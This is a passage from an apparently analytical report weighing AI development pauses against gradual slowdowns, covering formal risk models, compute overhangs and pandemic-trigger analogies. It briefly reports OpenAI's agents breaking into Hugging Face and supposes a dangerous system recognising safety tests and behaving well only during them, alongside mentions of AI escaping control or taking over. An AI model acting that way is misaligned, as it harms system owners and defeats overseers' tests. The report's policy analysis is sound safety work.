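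But the plan still ends in a single pause. Good evidence is a reason to save the delay for that pause, which a developer can't do after using most of it on a slowdown. A slowdown helps here only if it improves the evidence. If models normally pass through a band in three months and testers examine them every three months, the testers get one chance to recognise it. At half speed they get two. If each test has a 50 percent chance of success, the second raises the chance of a warning to 75 percent, provided that it can find what the first one missed.

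A slowdown also reduces how much capability grows while people are reacting. In the earlier model, with a margin of four doublings and a six-month wait before development stopped, the chance of overshoot was 11 percent. At half speed, capability grows as much in six months as it otherwise would in three, and the chance falls to 5 percent. A regulator can get the same protection by setting the trigger three-quarters of a doubling lower, which brings the stop forward by three months. If it knows how long stopping will take, it may lose less that way than by slowing development beforehand.

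The slowdown has a clearer advantage when nobody knows how long stopping will take. If stopping takes twelve months instead of the planned six, the chance of overshoot rises from 11 to 31 percent at full speed and from 5 to 11 percent at half speed. The slowdown has this advantage only if it is already in force when the delay begins, or if it can start much sooner than a pause. A cap that tightens automatically could meet this condition, unlike one that needs its own legislation.

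The remaining argument is that officials can adjust a limit on growth as they learn more. They can also extend or lift a pause, but each decision is then a choice between a standstill and full speed, and people may fight hard over it. *Pause For Thought* summarises similar objections from the 2023 debate. Nora Belrose expected the decision on when to lift a pause to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. Matthew Barnett pointed to moratoria that were meant to be temporary but became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

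A slowdown avoids some of these fights, but somebody has to decide, perhaps several times a year, how quickly the cap should rise, and companies will lobby over every change. felipecalerof describes two views of how to prepare for this. A government could introduce a weak limit early, when it costs little and meets less resistance, and tighten it if the evidence justifies doing so. Or it could wait to create the power to impose limits until it needs it, because officials who already have that power may use it when another measure would work better.

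Adjusting a rule as development proceeds can also do harm, depending on how the rule is adjusted. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considers a company that learns about a technology by developing it, in ways the regulator can't see. A fixed tax on research up to a hard quota gives the best worst-case result. Rules that change along the way and weren't designed for the worst case can do very badly, sometimes without limit. When the regulator learns too, the quota should change in response.

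### What the best worst-case guarantee covers

Koh and Sanguanmoo's result about adaptive speed limits does not by itself prove that gradual slowdowns are best, though it may appear to. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's level based on what it has learned so far.

The company may be keener to go ahead than society is, and it may or may not know more than the regulator. If it doesn't, no rule can guarantee a better result than the plan the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself.

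The harder part of the proof is to show that the speed limit never does worse. It could do worse if a company used its freedom below the limit in a way that hurt society. Suppose society gains 10 from the next step if the technology is good and loses 20 if it is bad, while the company gains 30 or loses 20. Society should go ahead if the chance that the technology is good is above two-thirds, and the company will want to if the chance is above 40 percent. If the company holds back even though the limit allows the step, it must put the chance below 40 percent. That is also below society's threshold of two-thirds, so stopping is better for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the same reasoning holds over many periods, when the company may also be waiting for more information.

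The guarantee would not hold for a company more cautious than society, perhaps because a court could make it pay for harms while its customers kept most of the benefits. Such a company might hold back a technology that people would be better off having.

A pause also fits the definition of an adaptive speed limit, since the regulator can keep the maximum at the same level for several periods. The theorem therefore favours a hard limit that responds to evidence, but it doesn't show whether the limit should rise gradually or stay flat for a year and then jump. The regulator may do best to keep the limit flat if people learn mostly by waiting, but it may have to raise the limit in small steps if they learn mostly from slightly stronger models.

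Koh and Sanguanmoo add safety work to the model by letting a bad technology become good over time, but more slowly at higher levels. An adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee. The regulator now has another reason to hold the technology at a low level, because problems in this model are easier to fix there. felipecalerof instead assumes that researchers make the most progress close to the danger. The two assumptions lead to different schedules, and there is little evidence about which is closer to the truth.

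They don't propose a number for the limit or say who should set it. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they judged that the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

### The case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that an economy should adopt a powerful new technology gradually, starting slowly and speeding up later. Their reason differs from the diminishing returns in the four-band example.

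In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. A sector should adopt when

gain from using the technology now > μ × λ × η × loss if a disaster finds the sector unable to switch back

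where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck with the technology.

Every year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt the technology first, and the others follow as society grows more confident. If every sector adopted at once, many would be unable to turn back if a disaster came.

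Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. A more productive technology should be adopted more slowly here because its damage grows with its abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so delaying a few years gives up relatively little. This result holds only when the possible damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

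Even this gradual path starts with something like a pause. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector should adopt the new technology for about the first 18 years in the slower-growth case, or for the first 9 in the faster one. This is partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one in their example, so early adopters gain nothing. The 20 percent figure also involves judgment, since they doubled a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI to allow for other kinds of harm.

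The model supports staged deployment more than it supports slowing frontier development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Keeping AI out of schools or hospitals would not help if an AI system escaped control in a laboratory. If the concern is automated AI research, the AI industry is the sector that matters most, and the model implies that it should adopt the technology last.

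It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2025) makes the opposite assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. If people discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing from delay, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. His case is stronger when adoption can be undone. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, describes this as a reversal of the precautionary argument.

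Gans's argument works well for visible, limited harms, such as students learning less when they rely on chatbots, because a few schools can try the technology and give it up. The argument works badly for an irreversible loss of control, because people would learn about the harm only from the catastrophe itself. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn about the harms or raise the risk, and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors could be worthwhile.

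*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a procedure of that kind. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or only a limited trial. After a trial, it decides whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it. In the model, this procedure gives the best possible result for society. A tax can't, because developers differ in how dangerous they think their systems are and the regulator can't observe these beliefs. A limited trial spreads deployment over time so that people can learn from it, but this model, like the other adoption models, deals with systems that already exist.

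### How an overhang changes the comparison

The main argument for slowing frontier development rather than pausing it is that a pause can create an overhang. *Pause For Thought* notes that a six-month ban on large training runs might slightly slow work on better methods, because researchers would have fewer large models to experiment on, but it wouldn't slow progress in chips at all. If AI progress then arrives in one jump when the ban ends, people have less time to find problems in a moderately stronger model before they face a much stronger one.

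The ban may not cause much delay. According to the same summary, most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

The effect of the jump depends on when it happens. Suppose the critical window would last six months at full speed, and half of the progress that developers missed during the ban has built up as an overhang, which they work through at double speed once the ban ends. If the window is still a year away, they use up the overhang before they reach it and spend six months inside, as they would have without the ban. If the window starts right after the ban, they pass through it in three months, so the government has given up six months of progress and halved the time developers spend in the critical window.

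Limiting development to half speed throughout the window also delays progress by six months, but developers then spend twelve months in the window. In felipecalerof's terms, the slowdown stretches the curve of progress, whereas an early pause only shifts it to the right.

That comparison assumes that the slowdown overlaps the window and the pause misses it. A six-month pause inside the window would bring the time spent there to between nine and twelve months, depending on how much of the window was left when the overhang was released. A slowdown that ended before the window would fail in the same way as the early pause. However, a slowdown can cover a wide range of capability, so it is easier to make it overlap with a window whose location is unknown, but it also delays progress outside the window.

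felipecalerof also argues that a slowdown releases some of the pressure as it goes, because companies can put part of the new hardware and methods to use. This is true for limits that last equally long. With compute doubling every six months, a two-year pause leaves companies able to train with 16 times as much compute as the limit allows. Under a cap that doubles once a year, the gap is only fourfold.

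A one-year pause and two years under the slower cap both delay the largest runs by a year and leave a fourfold gap. In this simple calculation, the size of that overhang depends only on how many months of progress the limit has held back. The slowdown builds the overhang more gradually, which gives officials longer to decide what to do about it.

Governments can do a lot about the overhang, because companies can turn it into a sudden jump only if the government lets them. After a pause, a government could cap compute at the old level and raise the cap slowly. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that has paused for a year can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In that model, doing so is less risky than resuming with all its compute. Belrose doubted that governments would manage a gradual release, because the countries that had not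 paused would be catching up and the pressure to lift the limit all at once would grow.

A large overhang is a problem even while the limit holds. As chips and methods improve, exceeding the limit becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and those that do gain more. felipecalerof warns that a government might eventually have to relax the limit or start restricting chip factories and research, which would do far more economic damage.

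### Would an overhang really appear?

The argument depends on fast growth after a limit ends, which nobody has seen happen with AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for cases where a technology stood still while its most important input kept improving and then caught up quickly. Its answer is "No". Land speed records showed something similar for a while, but the fast growth didn't last, and few people worked on the problem. US navy tonnage between the world wars might be another example, though the other great powers' navies show no such pattern and the causes seem to have been different.

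This makes an automatic jump after a pause less plausible, but it isn't strong evidence about AI. Few technologies have been held back while their inputs improved as quickly as AI chips are improving, and a company can move chips from serving customers to training within days. AI Impacts itself concludes that nobody knows whether rapid growth would follow a pause.

An overhang could also shrink by itself under a long limit. Chip makers improve partly through practice and large orders. felipecalerof argues that if a cap on research compute lasted five years, companies would order fewer chips, and the chips would improve more slowly. A six-month ban is too short for this, because companies would keep buying chips to prepare for its end.

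How much the hardware overhang shrinks depends on the demand for chips outside training. felipecalerof notes that the industry is already short of compute, which might leave less hardware unused. But companies would probably use the chips freed from training to serve customers, and could still train on them later. A rule like the AI Futures Project's customer floors, which protects companies' revenue by directing compute to customers, also sustains demand for new chips. The limits that companies find easiest to accept may therefore leave the largest overhang.

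Progress might also slow for other reasons, such as limits on power supplies or on how quickly thousands of chips can exchange data. If a cap rose gradually until nobody could carry out a larger run, it could then be lifted without a jump. Reaching that point might take many years, and felipecalerof is not confident about any of these predictions, because they depend on how the chip industry responds to lower demand.

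### When a full pause is still better

felipecalerof thinks the best policy may combine a slowdown with a pause. A government could slow development as it approached the critical window, stop it inside the window for a while, and then let it advance slowly again. Under four conditions, which felipecalerof lists briefly, the full stop should do most of the work.

A pause is better when harm jumps suddenly at some level of capability. If every model below that level is safe and every model above it is disastrous, a slowdown only delays the disaster, unless somebody stops in time or the extra months produce a solution. A pause below that level prevents the disaster for as long as the pause lasts. The government still has to pause before development reaches that level, so it needs the kind of safety margin described earlier.

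A pause also makes more sense if much of what researchers learn from weak models still applies to dangerous ones. The government can then pause early, when a year of waiting adds little state hazard. Staying in the critical window is riskier, because thieves have longer to steal a dangerous model and users have longer to misuse it. felipecalerof warns that time spent in the window without useful work could do more harm than good.

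The choice is less clear when no early signs show where the danger lies. People who move slowly then learn nothing about how close they are to it, which removes one of the best reasons to keep moving. But they also have no reason to favour one level over another. If the danger were equally likely to lie in any of the four bands, and each extra month spent in a band helped less than the last, it would be best to spread twelve months evenly. A single pause is better only if people can learn something while they wait, for example by inventing better tests, or if the government is prepared to stop for as long as it takes.

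Finally, a gradual slowdown may not provide enough time at any one level to finish the necessary work. Suppose researchers need to complete a project on models in the critical band, and an unfinished project has no value. If the project takes three months, the developer with twelve months of delay available can stop for three months in every band and is certain to finish in the right one. If it takes six months, the developer can cover only the two likeliest bands, and the chance of success is 70 percent. If it takes nine months, spreading the delay evenly guarantees failure, and the best option is one long pause in the first band, which has a 40 percent chance of success.

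## How much catastrophe risk do formal models say a slowdown removes?

A formal model can quantify how the value of a delay depends on its timing and on what researchers learn during it. In Gan's scenario, AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with the idle research chips moved to safety work, cuts the risk to 15 percent. Starting the same pause 15 months later leaves the risk at about 50 percent.

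These figures follow from judgments about AI, not from measurements. The most important judgment, how much a month of safety research achieves, is supported by the least evidence.

### How Gan's model turns delay into risk

The model covers the 18 months in which one lab goes from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At full speed, the lab uses 45 percent of its compute for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

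Capability research moves the lab up the range, and it goes faster as compute grows and as the lab's own models become better researchers. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects against every later model. Gan measures this knowledge by its effect on danger, so that each extra 0.69 halves the hazard. The hazard in any month is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)

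In an invented example, the current model has a state hazard of 0.02 a month, the step hazard is 0.4 for the whole range, and the lab covers 5 percent of the range each month. Without any safety knowledge, the total hazard is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04 a month. Safety knowledge of 1.39 halves this twice, to 0.01. If the lab then stops advancing, only the state hazard remains, and the total falls to 0.005.

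A 75 percent probability of catastrophe over the whole run corresponds to a cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) of about 1.39. The sum stops when AI reaches the top of the range, on the assumption that an expert-level AI still under human control could help keep its successors safe.

In Gan's model, moving chips to safety research speeds it up by much less than the increase in chips. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety progress needs no dedicated chips, because the lab learns from watching the models it already runs. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. If a lab stops capability research and moves those chips to safety, the share rises from 5 to 55 percent, but safety research goes only about 2.2 times as fast. With all the lab's chips, it would go 2.7 times as fast.

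### Where the numbers come from

The paper is a preprint, and Gan says its magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the simulations, and Gan checked the output.

The 18-month and 75 percent figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments, as is its suggestion that capping companies' risk might reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan models that policy as an initial 12-month pause with ordinary safety research and no growth in compute, then calculates how productive the research must be for the pause to reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. The result is 8.3 percent of later hazard removed per month.

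This makes part of the result circular. Gan chose the productivity of safety research at which an early pause works, so the model can't provide independent evidence that it does. Under Gan's equations, if safety research were half as productive and the full-speed risk stayed at 75 percent, the pause that leaves a 15 percent risk would instead leave about 38 percent. At a quarter of the productivity, it would leave about 56 percent.

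The 75 percent full-speed risk matters less for comparing policies. Gan cites much lower figures, including 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 from Samotsvety Forecasting and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and safety research removed the same proportion of the hazard, the same pause would cut the risk to about 1.2 percent. The best date to pause would not change, because all the hazards would shrink by the same proportion.

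For this scenario, Gan also assumes that the hazard from each unit of capability rises ninefold from the bottom to the top of the range. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the upper half, which the lab covers in the last three months. The chance of catastrophe in the first 15 months is about 29 percent. If none has happened by then, the chance in the last three months is about 65 percent.

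### What a month of delay is worth

A month's pause adds knowledge that lowers all the hazard still to come, but it also adds a month of living with the current model. The net benefit is

value of a month = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

Pausing for a month at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points. A month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to knowledge when the remaining cumulative hazard is 1.386, and the pause itself adds 0.002 to the hazard. The net reduction in cumulative hazard is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117.

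Both parts of the formula make pausing less valuable over time. The hazard of standing still rises as models become more dangerous, and the hazard still ahead falls because some of the danger has already passed. With ordinary safety research, the value of a month's pause turns negative just before month 16. This happens at month 14.8 if the lab uses all its chips to serve customers during the pause, and at month 16.7 if it moves its capability researchers' chips to safety.

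The table applies Gan's equations to several starting dates. The last column shows results for a 12-month pause during which the lab moves its chips to safety work. After the pause, the lab follows its original path exactly a year late.

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Hazard of standing still, per month | Value of one month of ordinary safety research | Risk left by a 12-month pause with extra safety research |
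|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 15% |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 19% |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 31% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.088 | −0.009 | 63% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 81% |

Delaying the pause by six months from the start of the scenario adds four percentage points to the final risk, while delaying it from month 16 to month 17 adds 18 points. A pause that starts in month 17 is worse than no pause, because the lab spends a year with a very dangerous model and there is little hazard left to prevent. A government that is unsure how far development has gone should therefore lean towards pausing early. However, the scenario begins when AI automates software engineering, so the table doesn't support pausing years before that.

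### When a later pause is better

Gan tests two reasons to wait. Safety research might become more productive as models improve, and knowledge gained from early models might be less useful for later ones.

Neither reason makes much difference alone. If productivity triples and knowledge keeps its full value, the best date is still the start of the run. If productivity stays constant and half the knowledge is lost over the run, the best date is month 2.1, but waiting until then reduces the final risk by only 0.03 percentage points.

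With both changes together, the best date to pause moves to month 9.2. A pause then leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate one. Although waiting is best in this case, pausing nine months too early adds less risk (about three percentage points) than pausing about four months too late, at month 13.5 (almost five).

A calendar date would still be a poor trigger, because nobody knows how long the run will take. Gan repeats the calculation for a run of 36 months and finds that the best start moves from month 9.2 to month 26.1. Starting then leaves about six percentage points less risk than an immediate pause, a larger advantage than in the short run. In Gan's equations, capability is 18 percent of the way up its range at month 9.2 of the short run and 26 percent of the way up at month 26.1 of the long run. A trigger based on capability would therefore have to move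 much less than one based on the calendar, provided that someone could measure capability well enough.

### What happens under a monthly ceiling

A government may also want to keep the hazard below a ceiling every month. The pause then has to begin before the hazard exceeds the ceiling and produce enough knowledge to keep the hazard below it after development resumes. The table gives the results for a 12-month pause when safety research triples in productivity and half the knowledge is lost.

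| Ceiling on monthly hazard | Chance of catastrophe in a month at the ceiling | Starting dates that qualify | Risk left by the best of these dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | none | – |
| 0.15 | 14% | months 13.5 to 15.8 | 32% |
| 0.30 | 26% | months 8.5 to 16.7 | 27% |
| 0.50 | 39% | any date up to month 17.2 | 27% |

With a ceiling of 0.15, the government has to start the pause within a 2.3-month window. If it starts earlier, researchers are still learning slowly and much of their knowledge fades, so the final models exceed the ceiling. If it starts later, the lab has already exceeded the ceiling. Looser ceilings allow a wider range of start dates, but even 0.15 is very loose, since a month at that level carries a 14 percent chance of catastrophe.

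The ceiling can also rule out a safer choice. An immediate pause leaves a total risk of 30 percent but fails the 0.15 test because the hazard is too high near the end. The best pause date that passes leaves 32 percent. A regulator that strictly enforced this ceiling would therefore accept slightly more total risk to limit the hazard in the worst month.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard does not guarantee a low total risk either. Gan's main ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, and development may take up to 30 months. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed.

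How a lab prepares for the ceiling matters a great deal. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the main ceiling, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times to reach the ceiling. If every chip goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both keep the hazard under the ceiling and limit the delay to a year.

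The paper includes a plan that does both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the level Gan assumes. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original path with an eighth of its compute and puts the rest into safety. Customers get no service for 30 months. The remaining risk is 8 percent if productivity is 69 percent of the assumed level, and 2 percent if it matches that level. A lab that continues at full speed until it reaches the same ceiling, and only then slows down, uses the same year of delay and leaves a risk of about 65 percent.

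### How the rules compare

Gan compares six rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Besides the main scenario, these include weaker and stronger research, research productivity that grows with capability or with compute, knowledge that fades, safety work that also advances capability, and danger that continues after the run ends. In each version, the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent, and every rule except the safety floor delays development by up to a year.

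| Rule | Change in risk in the main scenario | Range over the ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors for customers and safety | falls 59 points | falls 15 to 71 points |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | falls 55 points | falls 21 to 68 points |
| Safety floor, with chips taken from customers | falls 29 points | falls 7 to 44 points |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | falls 12 points | falls 6 to 17 points |
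| Monthly ceiling on hazard | falls 10 points | from a rise of 24 to a fall of 74 |
| Minimum age for models used in research | falls 7 points | from a rise of 12 to a fall of 36 |

Compute floors and a pause with safety research do well throughout because they increase safety work early. Under the floors in the main scenario, the run takes 30 months and 25 percent of compute goes to safety. By the end, researchers know enough to cut the hazard by a factor of about 65, compared with about 5 at full speed. Most of the delay from a fixed compute share comes while models are still fairly weak. This is an advantage in Gan's main scenario, but much of the delay would be wasted if useful safety work had to wait for stronger models.

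In this model, how the idle research chips are used matters more than the pause itself. The pause cuts risk by 12 points if those chips serve customers and by 55 points if they go to safety. The safety floor, which doesn't slow development at all, cuts risk by more than twice as much as a year's pause with every chip serving customers. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a pause with all compute serving customers, so a government that followed it would give up most of the benefit.

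The ceiling and the minimum age add most of their delay late in the run, when the state hazard is high. If safety research is weak, the lab must stay in the dangerous range longer to meet the ceiling. For example, a hazard of 0.05 a month for 40 months gives a cumulative hazard of 2, which implies an 86 percent probability of catastrophe. Late delay works much better when safety research speeds up with capability or compute. It also helps when danger continues after the run, because knowledge gained near the end then protects people longer.

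The ceiling does poorly partly because Gan's simulated lab makes no extra safety effort until it reaches the ceiling. A real company that expected a ceiling could start that effort earlier, and a regulator could require it to. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against last-minute compliance than against limits on risk.

The size of the effects also depends on holding the full-speed risk at 75 percent. If models are equally dangerous but research is only half as productive, the full-speed risk rises to almost 94 percent. The main ceiling then cuts it to 88 percent but puts development up to 33 months behind. If Gan instead makes the models less dangerous to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, the same ceiling raises the risk by about seven percentage points.

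### When slowing down raises risk

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only increases the time people spend with dangerous models. Suppose a lab's models have a state hazard of 0.01 a month and the steps it plans add a hazard of 0.1 in all. If the lab takes ten months to complete the steps, the state hazard adds up to 0.1 and the total is 0.2. If it takes twenty, the steps still add 0.1, but the state hazard adds up to 0.2 and the total rises to 0.3.

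In Gan's scenario, compute floors would then raise the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. A minimum age for research models would raise it to about 92 percent, because it adds most of its delay near the top of the range. Floors raise the risk only when safety research is extremely weak. They still raise it when safety research is one hundredth as productive as assumed, but lower it by about 15 points when it is a quarter as productive. The minimum age still raises the risk by about 12 points at a quarter of the assumed productivity and by about 6 points at half.

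An early pause can reduce the risk even if researchers learn nothing. While the lab waits 12 months, its compute quadruples, so it can do capability research twice as fast when it resumes. It then covers the range in about 11 months instead of 18 and spends less time at each dangerous level. Waiting adds only 0.03 to cumulative hazard because the first model is fairly safe, while the faster run removes 0.20, so the risk falls by almost five percentage points.

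A pause has no benefit if it starts too late. After month 12.8, waiting with the current model adds more hazard than the faster run removes, and a pause that starts at month 15 raises the risk by nearly eight points. A pause also has no benefit if the government makes the lab follow its original path at its original speed, because the pause then adds a year of state hazard without removing any hazard.

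This makes it hard to choose how quickly to restart after a pause. A slow restart leaves more chips for safety research, so it is better if that research works. If the research is worthless, a fast restart is better, but only if Gan is right that step hazard depends on the distance covered and not on the speed. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, as people who worry about an overhang believe, the faster run could cancel the benefit.

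### Bostrom's case for pausing later

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, and in this model the danger comes when someone launches it. If the chance of catastrophe would be p₀ with an immediate launch, then after a delay it is

p₀ × e^(−R)

where R adds up the progress made in each phase, at that phase's rate. Waiting has a cost because people continue to die of ordinary causes and the benefits of AI come later. Suppose this cost is B per year, as a fraction of the value of a successful launch, and safety research reduces the remaining risk p at a rate of r per year. If life after a successful launch is worth far more than life before it, waiting is worthwhile as long as

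r × p > B × (1 − p)

The left side is the gain in the chance of success, and the right side is the loss from delaying it. The developer should launch once the risk falls to B/(B + r). With Bostrom's standard figures, B is 5.5 percent a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers cut the risk at a rate of 90 percent a year for the first three months after AGI appears, then 50 percent a year for one year, and 10 percent a year after that. A risk that starts at 50 percent falls to 28 percent after the first three months and to 14 percent after the next year. While the rate is 50 percent a year, the developer should accept no more than a 7 percent risk, so it keeps waiting. When the rate drops to 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk rises to 34 percent, so the developer launches immediately, ending a 15-month pause.

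The developer launches despite a remaining 14 percent chance of killing everyone, because waiting longer would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay. That conclusion depends heavily on how much people alive today stand to gain, and Bostrom counts only their interests. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper defended this focus as one component of a more complex ethical view. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept less risk and wait longer.

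Before AGI, researchers in this example might reduce the risk by only 10 percent a year. At that rate, they would need about 12 years to reduce it as much as they do in the 15-month pause. This is why Bostrom often recommends speeding up development before AGI and then pausing for some months or a few years. That reason to hurry would not apply if the fast phases never came.

### Letting test results set the length of the pause

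In another model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. The initial chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk, for example, fails the test 30 percent of the time.

By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. If the system passes, the estimated risk falls to 24 percent, and if it fails, the estimate rises to 64 percent. After two passes the estimate is 13 percent, and after two failures it is still 56 percent, even though researchers have spent more time making the system safer.

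Because the estimates differ so much, no fixed date can be right for every system. The best plan is a policy that specifies whether to launch or wait after each possible set of test results. Under this policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's calculations, this always does better on average than the best fixed pause, though the improvement looks small because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

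The policy relies on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones. If a dangerous system could recognise the tests and behave well during them, a pass would be very weak evidence of safety. The policy also relies on decision-makers accepting failed results. A company that had already announced a launch date might find reasons to ignore them.

Gan's regulator chooses a rule in advance, without learning how productive safety research is, and checks whether the rule would work at the lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out. This protects against overoptimism but can make the delay longer than necessary. A regulator could combine this caution with learning by starting with a rule that works if safety research is weak, then easing it if experiments show that the research is stronger.

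### Why the two models disagree

In both models, the best time to pause depends on what researchers learn and what is lost by waiting. The recommended dates differ mainly because the models place the danger at different points. In Bostrom's multiphase model, AI creates no catastrophe risk until launch, so developers lose no protection by delaying the pause while they build and study the system. They should pause when researchers learn fastest.

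In Gan's scenario, much of the catastrophe risk comes during development. Learning is faster near the end, but a late pause can't undo the risk from earlier months. Even if a pause at month 15 removed all later risk, the total would still be about 29 percent, because that much builds up in the first 15 months. An ordinary 12-month pause at the start leaves a total risk of only 15 percent.

They also differ in how much risk they assign to pausing. At full speed, the state hazard reaches 0.6 a month at the top of Gan's range. Bostrom considers that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous, and in one example doubles the ordinary death rate to 5 percent a year. Over a year, Gan's hazard is more than 140 times as large. At that level of risk, developers could not safely spend a year studying the finished system without much better containment than Gan's full-speed lab has.

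The results also depend on the assumptions about learning. Gan's main scenario keeps productivity constant, and the more favourable version only triples it, whereas Bostrom assumes a sudden burst. Waiting can be worthwhile in Bostrom's model even if early knowledge doesn't fade, because a late pause still comes before all of the danger. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes before a late pause, so waiting is worthwhile only if productivity rises and early knowledge fades.

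The best pause also differs in length because Gan and Bostrom treat delay differently. Gan caps the delay at 12 months, to represent the time before a rival catches up, and doesn't convert lost services into risk. If the only aim is to reduce total risk, the best choice at any date is then either no pause or the full 12 months, because standing still becomes safer as knowledge builds up. Bostrom counts every month of waiting as a loss, so the best pause ends when safety progress becomes too slow to make up for it.

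Part of the disagreement may come from what people mean by AGI, which Bostrom deliberately leaves undefined. If AGI means a system that can automate software engineering and help with safety research, it appears at the start of Gan's scenario, and moving quickly to AGI and then pausing would put the pause where Gan recommends it. If AGI means a system that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, it appears at the end, when a pause does more harm than good in Gan's model.

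## What happened where early triggers and staged limits were tried outside AI?

No government has stopped AI development at a trigger, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer before any model tested it. The closest evidence on how safety margins work in practice comes from other fields. During the COVID-19 pandemic, cities had to impose restrictions before their hospitals filled. Fisheries managers have to limit catches without knowing exactly how many fish are in the sea. In both cases the limit was uncertain, measures took time to work, and acting early was expensive.

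### Why Austin's triggers sat far below hospital capacity

In spring 2020 the leaders of Austin, Texas, asked researchers when the city should go back into lockdown. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) simulated the epidemic in the metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people. In the simulation, a lockdown starts when the seven-day average of new COVID hospital admissions passes a trigger. It ends when admissions fall below the trigger again and COVID patients fill less than 60 percent of the 3,240 beds available for them.

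The best trigger for a lockdown was 80 hospital admissions a day until the end of September 2020, and 215 a day after that. If each patient stayed ten days (an invented figure), 80 admissions a day would fill 800 beds, about a quarter of capacity. The trigger had to be this low because people who caught the virus before the lockdown would still fall ill during it. In the main projection, the lockdown began in mid-June, but hospital numbers didn't peak until late July. An earlier model of Austin, in *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, projected that starting the first restrictions two weeks late would bring the peak forward by four weeks and leave too few intensive-care beds.

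With the best triggers, the city spent an average of 135 days in lockdown up to September 2021, and hospitals stayed within capacity in all 300 simulations. An even lower trigger of 50 admissions a day would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have added more than 150 days of lockdown.

The best triggers also depended on the assumption that restrictions and precautions would cut transmission to high-risk people by 95 percent, which nobody could guarantee. If the reduction was only 80 percent, the best triggers fell to 30 and 110 admissions a day, and the average time in lockdown rose to 346 days. A trigger also limits only the harm it's designed for. In the simulations, the 135-day plan kept hospitals from overflowing but led to nearly 3,000 deaths, compared with about 80 if the city stayed in lockdown throughout.

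### Four stages compared with two

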